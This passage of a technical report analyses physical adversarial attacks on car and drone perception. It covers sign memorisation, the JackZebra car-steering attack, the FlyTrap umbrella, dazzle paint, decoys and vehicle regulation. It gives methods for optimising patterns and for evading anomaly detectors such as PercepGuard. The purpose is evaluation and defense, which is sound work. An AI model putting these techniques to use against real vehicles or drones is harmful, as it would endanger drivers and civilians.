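Some of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars still behaved as if it were there. A normal tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

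If a car stores a sign after one clear view, an attacker trying to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but an attacker trying to create a false sign has to succeed only once. A car that brakes when any one sensor reports an object has the same trade-off, except that its reports come from different sensors instead of different moments.

Most earlier studies averaged an attack's success over all camera frames, which ignores this effect. Wang and colleagues propose a different calculation. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal parts and measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, it gets $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The estimated success rates for the whole system are

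$$\text{hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{create} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away, travels at 10 metres per second and needs one second to memorise the sign. It gets three chances, one in each 10-metre stretch. If an attack works in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames in these stretches, its average success rate is 73%. The chance of hiding the sign from the system is only $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 36\%$, because the attack must succeed in every stretch. If a false sign had the same success rates, the system would accept it with probability $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 99\%$, since one success is enough. If the car needed only half a second to memorise a sign, the chance of hiding it would fall to 13%.

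Wang and colleagues applied this system-level estimate to printed stop signs and research models that the attacker knew fully. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% by the ordinary average to 6.6% by the system-level estimate, and FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The rate for the attack by Zhao and colleagues fell proportionally least, from 87.1% to 45.1%. Their method for creating a false sign had a higher rate by the system-level estimate, at 87.6%, although its ordinary average was only about a third of the figure for hiding a sign.

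The formula multiplies the success rates as if each stretch were independent. But a pattern that works in one stretch may be more likely to work in the next, so in the example the chance of hiding the sign could be as high as 50%, the lowest success rate of any stretch. The memorisation time is also uncertain. The experiments show that one second is enough but don't establish the minimum, so Wang and colleagues averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

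Memorisation probably does not explain all of the attacks' failures on the road. The one car that did not remember signs still resisted all six patterns, and the only car that the patterns fooled did remember signs. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, but nobody outside the companies can examine them.

If memorisation did protect the other cars, the slow test speed helped them. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park they used. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, its chance of hiding it for the whole approach would be about 9% at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to the slow speed, and testers should repeat the test at normal speed on a closed track.

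### Leading a car to the wrong destination

In the sign study, one missed frame could defeat the attacker. Such tests do not measure the advantage of an attacker who can see the car's response and correct it. *Beyond Crash* describes such an attack, JackZebra, in which the attacker's car drives ahead of the victim's and shows patterns on a rear screen. The attacker aims to make the victim's car follow, without crashing, to a place its passenger did not choose.

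Before the drive, the attacker optimises five patterns, each meant to steer the victim in a particular direction. The optimisation alternates between improving the pattern and changing the background and navigation data to make it fail, so the finished pattern works in a range of scenes. On the road, a rear-facing camera measures how far the victim is from the attacker's route and which way it is heading. The software then shows the pattern most likely to correct the error, and switches to a stronger one if the victim turns too little.

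The researchers tested this in a simulator on two driving models that steer mainly from a front camera. They gave each of 13 ordinary routes three false destinations, which required the victim to take one, two or three wrong turnings. Against each model, the victim reached the false destination on 34 of 39 routes, or 87%. The attack succeeded less often on longer routes, at 10 of 13 with three turnings. The researchers attribute the failures to simulator crashes, traffic that separated the cars, and narrow roads.

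The individual patterns were less reliable than this. One of the models steered in the intended direction after only 73% of pattern changes. If a route needed five changes and every one had to work, the attacker would succeed about 21% of the time. The actual success rate was four times as high because the attacker could notice and correct errors. A test that showed each pattern once and counted the intended responses would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger.

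The victim car also drove smoothly. By the researchers' measures, it braked hard less often than on the same routes without an attack, and it never ran a red light, though it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. VisionGuard, which checks for erratic driving, might not detect an attack like this. Comparing the car's position with its planned route could, since the car has to leave that route for the attack to succeed.

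On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. In two of the other three, heavy rain blurred the screen. In the third, low sun reflected off the screen and changed its colours.

The physical evidence is much more limited. The researchers used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. They set the victim car to drive straight ahead and showed it a fixed sequence of patterns. In one room, the "left" pattern turned the steering an average of 20.5 degrees left, and the "right" pattern turned it 13.1 degrees right. These results show that a real camera can pick up the patterns and that the driving model responds to them. The experiment did not test a full-size car with LiDAR and a map, or the attacker's ability to correct errors, which made the simulated attack so successful.

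### What 30 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a tester attacks a car 30 times and never succeeds. The attack may still work some of the time. If its true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 trials, this gives 9.5%. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

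| Trials, all without a successful attack | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 9.5% may still be useful to an attacker, who would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

Shrestha and colleagues use the same formula for their printed decals. At 95% confidence, their limit of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials without a success. If the decals had worked 12.1% of the time, as in simulation, there would still have been a 7% chance of no successes in 21 trials. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the attack had become weaker or had failed by chance.

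Testers also have to avoid counting repeated measurements as separate trials. Thirty frames from one drive are not 30 trials, because the light, the pattern and the car are the same in all of them. Shrestha and colleagues had 2,534 test images but only three test vehicles, so they calculated uncertainty from the three vehicles. Similarly, 30 drives past one printed sign on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about a second printing of the sign or a cloudy morning.

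Even 3,000 independent trials would measure only how often the tested attack works. A different pattern has its own success rate, which the formula does not cover. Testers would have to search for more effective attacks to find out whether any exist.

### Giving the attacker another turn

In an adaptive evaluation, that search can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, so the tester first has to show that the attack is competent. A few checks can reveal a weak attack.

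One way to check whether an attack failed because the detector is resistant or because the attack was weak is to compare the optimised pattern with a random one. If random colours do as well, as they did under ALLUDE's moving cameras, the optimisation has not found anything useful for those conditions, and the test provides little evidence of the detector's resistance. Another way is to make the attacker's task easier until the attack works. Shrestha and colleagues' printable pattern, which had to work on every vehicle, succeeded on 10 of 24 selected images. When they optimised a separate pattern for each image, all 24 attacks succeeded. This showed that their method could defeat the model, and that the requirement to use one pattern everywhere had limited the attack.

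Testers should also check whether the attack's optimisation worked, because a low success rate can reflect a failed search rather than a resistant model. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' runs, where the attacker had full access to the model, the error that the attack was supposed to reduce rose by 8%. It fell by 12% against a similar model.

The defense then becomes part of the attacker's objective. For the alarm that adds up mismatches until a total $S$ passes a threshold $h$, the attacker could solve

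$$\min_{a \in A}\; L_{\text{hide}}(a) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; S(a) - h\big).$$

The first term is large when the system still detects the object, and the second penalizes attacks that would raise the alarm. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker give more weight to avoiding the alarm. If the defense contains a step with no useful gradient, such as a vote, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search and then test the result on the real system. The tester reports how often the best attack hides the object without raising the alarm, and how much stronger or more visible the attack had to become.

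*Beyond Crash* tests a defense against an attack that had not been redesigned to counter it. The added software smooths parts of the image where colour changes unusually sharply, as is typical of adversarial patterns. With it, the attack succeeded on 9 of 14 routes instead of 13. On four of the five routes where the attack failed, the victim drifted away only after completing 98% to 99% of the false route. If the smoothing had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 16% of the time. An attack adapted to the smoothing could do better, so the result is closer to a best case for this defense than to a fair estimate.

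Developers who run adaptive tests on their own defenses can still miss attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses, although many of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. An independent team is useful because it has no stake in the design and doesn't share the designers' assumptions. It should also be free to change the attack's goal, for example from hiding an object to making the car stop. The team should report how many days it worked and what access it had. Finding nothing in two weeks without access to the software is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who has a captured unit and six months.

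### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded tools that make this kind of testing easier. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, supported work on theory, defenses and evaluation. Its most useful products for testers are public. Armory runs the same attacks against different defenses under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM began, is a library of attacks and defenses. APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. Google researchers also contributed exercises in which testers try to break weak defenses, since attacking a defense well is a separate skill.

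Armory's tests include object detection in simulated street scenes, with colour images and depth data as separate inputs. Designers can use these tests to see whether a second kind of data helps against a patch. Because the scenes are simulated, a good result corresponds to the first two rows of the table at the start of this section. By 2024, DARPA was preparing to pass GARD's results to the Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI.

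A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is aimed at the last row. Under plans DARPA published in 2025, it will build a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that the military expects to field within one to three years. The team is meant to combine physical patterns with cyber attacks and electronic warfare, which academic studies usually test separately. The plans describe how to organise such tests but contain no success rates. Detailed results may stay secret, because an enemy could learn from them which attacks work. Even this team works on a schedule and within safety rules, unlike the opponents that drones face in war.

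## Comparing test results with the conditions drones meet in war

In Ukraine, both armies fly large numbers of camera-guided drones against opponents who keep changing their methods. No test programme is as realistic, but the public evidence from the war consists mostly of photographs, wreckage and official statements, with almost no success rates. University experiments provide success rates, but only for consumer drones in quiet surroundings. Before applying a published robustness score to a military drone, an assessor has to know which of the score's assumptions fail in war.

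### How jamming pushed drones towards onboard vision

A remotely flown drone usually depends on radio signals from navigation satellites and its operator, and an opponent can jam both. According to *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, electronic warfare has been one of the main reasons for developing drones that can navigate and recognise targets without outside help.

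Jamming is most effective near the target. Suppose an operator flies a drone from 10 kilometres away towards a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. Received power falls with the square of distance, so when the drone is 1 kilometre from the truck and 9 kilometres from the operator, the jamming signal it receives is 81 times as strong as the operator's signal. At 100 metres from the truck, the ratio is nearly 10,000. Changing frequency rapidly offsets part of the jammer's advantage, but the operator is still most likely to lose control in the last seconds of the flight.

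Inertial sensors cannot replace the operator there. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, with the constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared used earlier, its position estimate would be off by 8 metres, and a truck moving at 50 km/h would have travelled 250 metres. A camera can follow the truck, and radio jamming does not affect the light it records.

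News reports often use "AI drone" for three different functions, each with its own weaknesses.

| Function | What the software compares | What a person still decides | How an opponent can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating by terrain images | The ground below with stored images or a map | The route and the target | Obscure or alter landmarks |
| Holding a target | Each new image with a picture of the object the operator marked | Which object to follow | Make the tracking box shrink, shift or jump to something else |
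| Choosing a target | Objects in view with classes learned in training | The area and the permitted classes | Disguise a real target, or make something worthless resemble one |

Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares camera images with a map to make a final course correction. Sharifi and colleagues note in their survey of small civil drones that visual navigation needs enough light, enough detail on the ground and a lot of computing power. Darkness or a snow-covered field can therefore make it fail even without an attack.

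LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee drone, which helps a pilot pick out a target and then follows it until impact. It can also work without a pilot, including under jamming. When a drone chooses a target itself, no person confirms the object. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* reports that the Russian Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026 could select the exact object themselves, whereas earlier systems helped a drone follow an object that an operator had already marked.

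### Why small drones have so little sensor diversity

Sharifi and colleagues report that low-cost drones with only a colour camera rely on GPS alone to navigate and lack the redundancy for sensor fusion. The added weight of more sensors shortens the flight, as the earlier hovering example showed. Running several models or fusing several sensors can also be too much for a small onboard processor. Sharifi and colleagues consider antennas that suppress jamming too heavy, power-hungry and expensive for most small drones.

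A $1,000 sensor costs $10 per mission on a reusable drone that flies 100 missions, but the full $1,000 on a drone that destroys itself on its only mission. RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000 for the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene attack drone that Ukraine has used since spring 2026. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays an article in The Telegraph, gives about $4,600. The sensor would add 17% to 22% to those prices.

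Jamming also reduces a drone's sensor diversity. A drone may take off with a satellite receiver, a radio link, a camera and motion sensors. If the enemy jams the first two, only the camera and motion sensors still work, and the motion sensors cannot detect a truck. An assessor should therefore count only the sensors that work under jamming, rather than all those on the data sheet. According to Vesti.bg, the Hornet resists jamming in another way, by using the Starlink satellite network.

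### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

The best controlled evidence on drones concerns the second function, holding a target. It comes from FlyTrap, the printed umbrella described earlier that makes a drone fly too close to the person it is following. Xie and colleagues presented FlyTrap at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

The software stores a picture of the person when tracking starts and draws its box around the best match in each new image. When the umbrella shrinks the box, the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original size. Let $s_h$ be the person's height, $s_u$ the width of the umbrella, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels and $d_0$ the starting distance. If the pattern produces a box whose sides are a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's width, the drone stops at the distance $d$ where

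$$\frac{r f s_u}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0.$$

For a person 1.7 metres tall with an umbrella 1.2 metres wide, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 4.2 metres if $r$ is 0.5. It would come within half a metre only if $r$ fell to 0.06. A pattern that always produces the same fraction therefore draws the drone only to a certain distance.

Xie and colleagues overcame this by simulating the whole approach and requiring the tracker's box to be smaller at each shorter distance. As the drone gets closer, its camera resolves finer details of the pattern, and the tracker locks on to a smaller and smaller part of it. They optimised the pattern over small changes in viewing angle, rotation and lighting, using videos of people opening umbrellas.

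In the tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the tracking box returned to its original size. They tried seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Two umbrellas optimised for the approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, while four umbrellas without that optimisation never did. The 100% success rate for reaching 9 metres is much weaker evidence, because several starting points were already closer than that. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate of about 65%, and the tests used a person and a place from the training videos.

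The researchers tested commercial drones in real flights without knowing their tracking models. They flew each drone ten times. The 9-metre threshold is the range of a net gun, and the 6-metre threshold is the range of a projector attack on stereo cameras.

| Drone | Starting distance | Outcome | Successes | Plausible true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
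| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 6 m | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Crashed | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

The DJI controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella, which supports the proposed explanation. Xie and colleagues drew the Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it with a net gun. Only one of their umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, so a patterned umbrella does not always work.

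Two other umbrellas had worked better than the successful one in the hand-carried tests. The successful umbrella's pattern resembles a standing person, and Xie and colleagues had made it without simulating the drone's approach. On recorded video, patterns of this type scored an average of 13.1% on models they had not been designed for, compared with 4.0% for patterns optimised for the approach. This score averages the attack's success over a range of required box sizes and confidence levels. A tester who ranked the patterns only by their results on known models would have chosen the wrong umbrella for an unfamiliar drone.

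The attack also shows how much a defense's score can depend on the attacker's knowledge. PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its movement, raised an alarm for 60.7% of the ordinary FlyTrap data. When the researchers redesigned the pattern to keep the box shaped like a person, the rate fell to 2.8%. The redesign lowered the alarm rate of VOGUES, which also checks a person's pose, from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES 66.3% of the time, so its alarms could not distinguish the redesigned attack from normal umbrella use.

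FlyTrap applies directly to a drone that watches or follows people. It is much less useful against an attack drone, which is supposed to hit its target, so drawing it closer does not protect anyone. Xie and colleagues also designed the pattern for distances up to about 20 metres, which a drone at 100 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. A defender would need a pattern that moves the tracker's box away from the target and works from much further away. The experiment shows that commercial trackers have an exploitable weakness, but it does not provide a success rate for military drones.

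### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to circulate online. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks and two paint designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the trucks' exteriors, including the tyres. At the time, Ukraine was using drones, including the Hornet, to attack Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

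Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. He said such stripes would certainly affect its performance if its training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the software learned from. But he expected any one design to work only briefly, because the drone's developers would retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint.

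A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defense technology, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. He added that a human always authorises drone strikes.

Other people doubted that the paint would help. Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian officer, told United24 Media that it would not stop his forces from burning the trucks. According to Charter97 (2026), a Russian war channel showed the camouflage to three commercial chatbots, which recognised the truck easily. But the officer gave no figures, and a chatbot running on large servers is a poor substitute for a small detector on a moving drone.

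Nobody has published a measured effect of the paint. Counting destroyed trucks would not provide one, because the count also depends on how many painted trucks were on the road. Vesti.bg reports that an open-source group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. If 5% of the trucks had been painted and the paint made no difference, about six or seven of the 130 hit should have been painted. If the paint halved the risk, the number should have been about three. But even if the paint had no effect, chance would produce three or fewer about 11% of the time, so 130 strikes are too few to settle the question. Ukraine's military could learn more by running its detector on images of painted and unpainted trucks at the same distances.

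The paint's effect also depends on which function the drone uses. The Hornet reportedly has a mode in which software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone attacks it. Stripes could stop the software from flagging the truck. But if the operator notices the truck and selects it, the tracker stores a picture of the striped truck, so the paint no longer makes the truck unfamiliar to the tracker. Newdick also points out that the stripes make trucks more conspicuous to people.

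A thermal camera would give these drones some of the sensor diversity they lack. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express as saying the paint pattern would not affect thermal sensors. Newdick, more cautiously, says infrared sensors may have no trouble with it, especially at longer wavelengths, but neither source gives a measurement.

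### Paint compared with an optimised pattern

Nobody has reported that the stripes were designed against a particular detector, as adversarial patterns are. Designing such a pattern requires access to the target model or a good substitute, while choosing stripes requires only a guess about what is missing from the training images. Broad stripes also remain visible from further away than fine detail. For the camera in the earlier example, a stripe 30 centimetres wide covers 3 pixels at 100 metres.

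FlyTrap provides the closest controlled comparison for drones. Xie and colleagues put photographs of the tracked person on simulated umbrellas and compared them with optimised patterns, using the same video score as above.

| Design on the umbrella | Same people and places as in the design images | New person and new place |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the tracked person | 36.0% | 12.6% |
| Pattern optimised without the approach | 33.9% | Not reported |
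| Pattern optimised for the approach | 53.6% | 34.0% |

A simple photograph did slightly better than the basic optimised pattern in familiar conditions. Full optimisation gave a larger advantage, especially with an unfamiliar person and place. The photographs are only a rough guide to the stripes because they imitate the target, whereas the stripes are meant to make a truck look unfamiliar. Still, this comparison and the earlier one between ALLUDE's textures and random colours both show that unoptimised designs can have a substantial effect. Testers should include such designs because they are cheap enough for an army to use on every truck.

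### Retraining after each new disguise

Humphreys's cycle suggests measuring a detector over time. Suppose an opponent introduces a new paint design every $P$ days, and the drone's developers need $R$ days to collect images, retrain the detector and load it onto the drones. If retraining fully removes the effect, the paint works for a share of the time equal to

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{R}{P}\right).$$

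Suppose the paint design on trucks changes every 30 days. One detector normally finds 90% of trucks but only 45% of those with a new design. Its developers need 10 days to update it and restore the 90% rate, so it finds 75% on average over the 30 days. Another detector finds 70% of trucks with a new design, but its developers need 30 days to update it, so it stays at 70%. The second detector would score higher on a benchmark with one new design, although the first finds more trucks over the month.

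These numbers are invented, and neither army publishes its retraining times. Newdick notes that developers can train detectors quickly with simulated images, which could remove the need to photograph thousands of painted trucks. Retraining on many designs might also teach a detector to rely more on a truck's shape than on its surface, which would make the next design less effective.

That tolerance can endanger civilians. De Cubber warned that a detector trained on military buses should not start reporting school buses, and the roads under attack carry both military and civilian traffic. If making a detector less strict so that it finds painted trucks raised the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags from 1% to 5%, it would flag about 48 of 950 civilian vehicles instead of about 10. An operator may be able to reject these false targets, but not when the drone chooses its own target.

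Developers could instead train the detector to look for the stripes, which Newdick says would mark a vehicle as Russian. Russia could respond by painting the same stripes on wrecks so that Ukraine wastes drones on them.

### Decoys that look armed on radar

Russia already uses decoy drones to make Ukraine waste weapons. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that fly alongside armed Shahed-type drones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radio waves back towards their source and makes the decoy's radar echo similar enough to an armed drone's that air defenses treat it as a threat.

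Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched, but the headline of the Ukrinform article he links to says about 40%. The share may vary from one attack to another, so 40% to 50% is a more reasonable estimate than either figure alone. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. He gives no breakdown, and there is no second estimate here to compare it with.

The effect of decoys on the defender depends mainly on the price of its interceptors. Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, half of them decoys, and Ukraine fires one interceptor at each. If the interceptors are $500,000 missiles, Ukraine spends $25 million shooting at decoys that together cost Russia less than $500,000. If they are the $2,500 Sting interceptor drones that Maurin mentions, it spends $125,000. Cheaper interceptors can therefore help even if Ukraine never learns to recognise the decoys.

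When a decoy copies an armed drone's radar echo, a radar that misidentifies it has still measured the echo correctly. Another sensor helps only if it measures something the decoy does not copy, and neither a radar nor a camera can directly detect a warhead inside. A designer should therefore list the differences between the decoy and the real weapon before choosing a sensor, since one that measures a copied feature could increase confidence in the wrong answer.

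Maurin also argues that decoys could mislead automated classifiers or use up their capacity. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest, but he says this is a proposal and not an observed result. As a soldier, he saw a human reaction to deception when a fake radio call prompted Russian troops to check a trench. He expects software trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy, so each new design would work for only a limited time, much like a new paint design.

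### What the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia revealed

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and software then selected the final target. Investigators believe the software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get past a building and never reached the tanks.

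Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the computer modules from this attack and from intact test drones were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed which classes of object to attack. The drones also had no control antennas, which was further evidence that they worked without a pilot.

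Defenders can use this information immediately. The terrain images show which landmarks the drone relies on, and the list of classes shows which objects to disguise. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenses now include plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. As with the zebra stripes, no published measurement shows whether the sheeting works.

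The capture of drones also weakens any claim that depends on the model staying secret. The press accounts mention images and target classes but don't say whether investigators copied the network's weights. However, a drone that recognises objects without a radio link has to carry those weights, and an unencrypted module does not protect them. An opponent who has the weights can optimise a pattern against the actual model instead of a substitute.

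A widely used drone is unlikely to stay out of enemy hands for long. If only 1% of drones came down with a readable module, independently of each other, the chance that the enemy had recovered at least one after 300 flights would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Encrypting the drone's software would make this harder, but the drone has to carry the means of decrypting it. Hardware for secure start-up and verification could help protect the software, though Sharifi and colleagues report that many low-cost drones lack it.

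Retraining a model can make a captured copy less useful to an attacker. FlyTrap's average score fell from 53.6% on known models to 4.0% on others, which suggests how much effectiveness an attacker might lose. However, the others were different trackers, and a retrained version of the same model would probably be more similar to the captured one. A tester can measure the loss directly by optimising an attack against last month's version and trying it on the current one.

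### What drone benchmarks leave out

In their survey, Sharifi and colleagues found no standard benchmark for small drones that systematically includes physical attacks. Researchers instead use ordinary image collections such as VisDrone and COCO, and have tested most defenses only in simulation or controlled laboratories. Sharifi and colleagues also found that researchers concentrate on detection scores and rarely trace how an error affects the drone's flight. FlyTrap did trace this effect, but used its own videos and measures, so its results are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

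The table compares common benchmark assumptions with conditions in Ukraine and suggests a more useful test for each.

| Benchmark assumption | Field condition | More useful test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is fixed | Russian trucks appeared in at least two paint designs | Let the attacker revise the design after each result |
| Objects belong to known classes and look familiar | Drones meet striped trucks and covered tanks, and air defenses meet unarmed copies of armed drones | Include disguised targets, decoys and civilian vehicles, and count wrong attacks separately |
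| Signals are clean | Jamming can remove satellite positioning and the operator's link | Repeat the flight with both signals gone |
| The model is secret | Investigators read the target classes from recovered modules | Give the attacker the model, then test the attack on later versions |
| The model never changes | Both sides adapt, and a disguise may work only until the next update | Measure the time from a new disguise to an updated drone, and the losses in between |

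## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

After testing, a maker has to decide whether the results justify putting a vehicle into service, and a buyer or regulator has to decide whether to accept them. Regulations and standards specify what to document and test, but the main ones for road vehicles set no limit on how often an attack on perception may succeed, so someone still has to use the evidence to justify a decision.

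### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle type in the countries that apply it. The US does not apply it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules, and its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes all amendments up to January 10, 2025. Governments were discussing further amendments in September 2026, but those listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, concern approval procedures, components and vehicles built in several stages.

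The manufacturer must assess every threat in the regulation's annex and "any other relevant risk", protect the vehicle in proportion to the risks, and test the protections before approval. The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the assessment rated high.

The maker's own ratings therefore influence what the authority tests. In the earlier ISO/SAE 21434 example, an attack's feasibility rose from very low to high once someone had published the method. A maker who rated the attack before publication could give the authority little reason to test it. To limit this problem, the regulation requires makers to keep the assessment current and to report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether the protections still work. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but the UK approval authority says the regulation maps closely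 to it (Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*).

The regulation sets no pass mark. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database. A buyer who wants to know what an approval shows about false laser returns has to ask the maker for the risk assessment and the test results.

### Attacks that break into no computer

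The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but does not define a cyber threat. Whether the regulation covers attacks using a sticker or a laser depends on how one reads the annex.

Satellite spoofing is the clearest case, because the annex names false GNSS messages. As protection, the annex prescribes verifying that messages are authentic and unaltered, but this does not stop an attacker who retransmits real signals.

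A false laser return probably counts as well, since the annex lists "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". But the protection it lists for this threat, security controls on systems with remote access, does nothing against laser pulses. The maker then has to find another, because the regulation requires one whenever the listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient.

The annex does not mention printed patterns. The best argument for including them is its example of someone using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading, which also doesn't involve breaking into a computer. But the magnet acts on the vehicle's own hardware, whereas a patterned sign is not part of the vehicle and the camera records it correctly. A maker could still have to treat the pattern as another relevant risk.

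ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when low sun makes a camera miss a sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats. Ordinary graffiti on a sign therefore falls under the standard, but it is less clear whether a sticker designed to deceive the camera does.

| Cause | Security: Regulation 155 | Safety: ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signal | Named in the annex | Excluded as a cybersecurity threat |
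| False laser return from an attacker | Probably covered as interference with a sensor | Covers accidental interference from other LiDARs |
| Printed pattern on a sign | Not named, but arguably another relevant risk | Covers graffiti and damage, unclear for a deliberate pattern |
| Real cone placed to stop the vehicle | Not named | Covers how the vehicle handles cones, whatever the motive |

These are interpretations of the wording, and an approval authority could reach different ones. A printed pattern could fall under both security and safety, or in practice under neither, if the security team regards it as a perception error and the safety team regards it as an attack. A maker can avoid this gap by making one team responsible for every missed or false object, whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. Some guidance already covers both subjects, such as BSI's safety standard *Road vehicles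 safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, which also outlines cybersecurity considerations.

The annex to Regulation 155 suggests that comparing data from different sources "could" reduce the risk from manipulated sensor data, and lists this measure beside threats such as falsified mileage and speed. The regulation does not require different kinds of sensor or explain how to combine them, so approval under it is not evidence that a second sensor would stop an attack on the first.

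### Rules for AI and for automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends road-vehicle safety standards to AI components. It covers errors in their output that could make a vehicle behave dangerously, and a maker that follows it provides a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Like ISO 21448, it is voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised people's attempts to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial inputs, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would include a printed pattern.

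For vehicles, however, Article 15 works only indirectly. Most of the act's duties do not apply to AI systems in products covered by certain EU laws, including vehicle-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules under those laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is a set of rules of this kind. EU aviation law treats civil drones similarly. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

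On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules written specifically for automated driving. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected them to take effect about a month later. The version that governs approvals, draft Regulation 185, will take longer. According to the official notice by the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, governments have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement do so.

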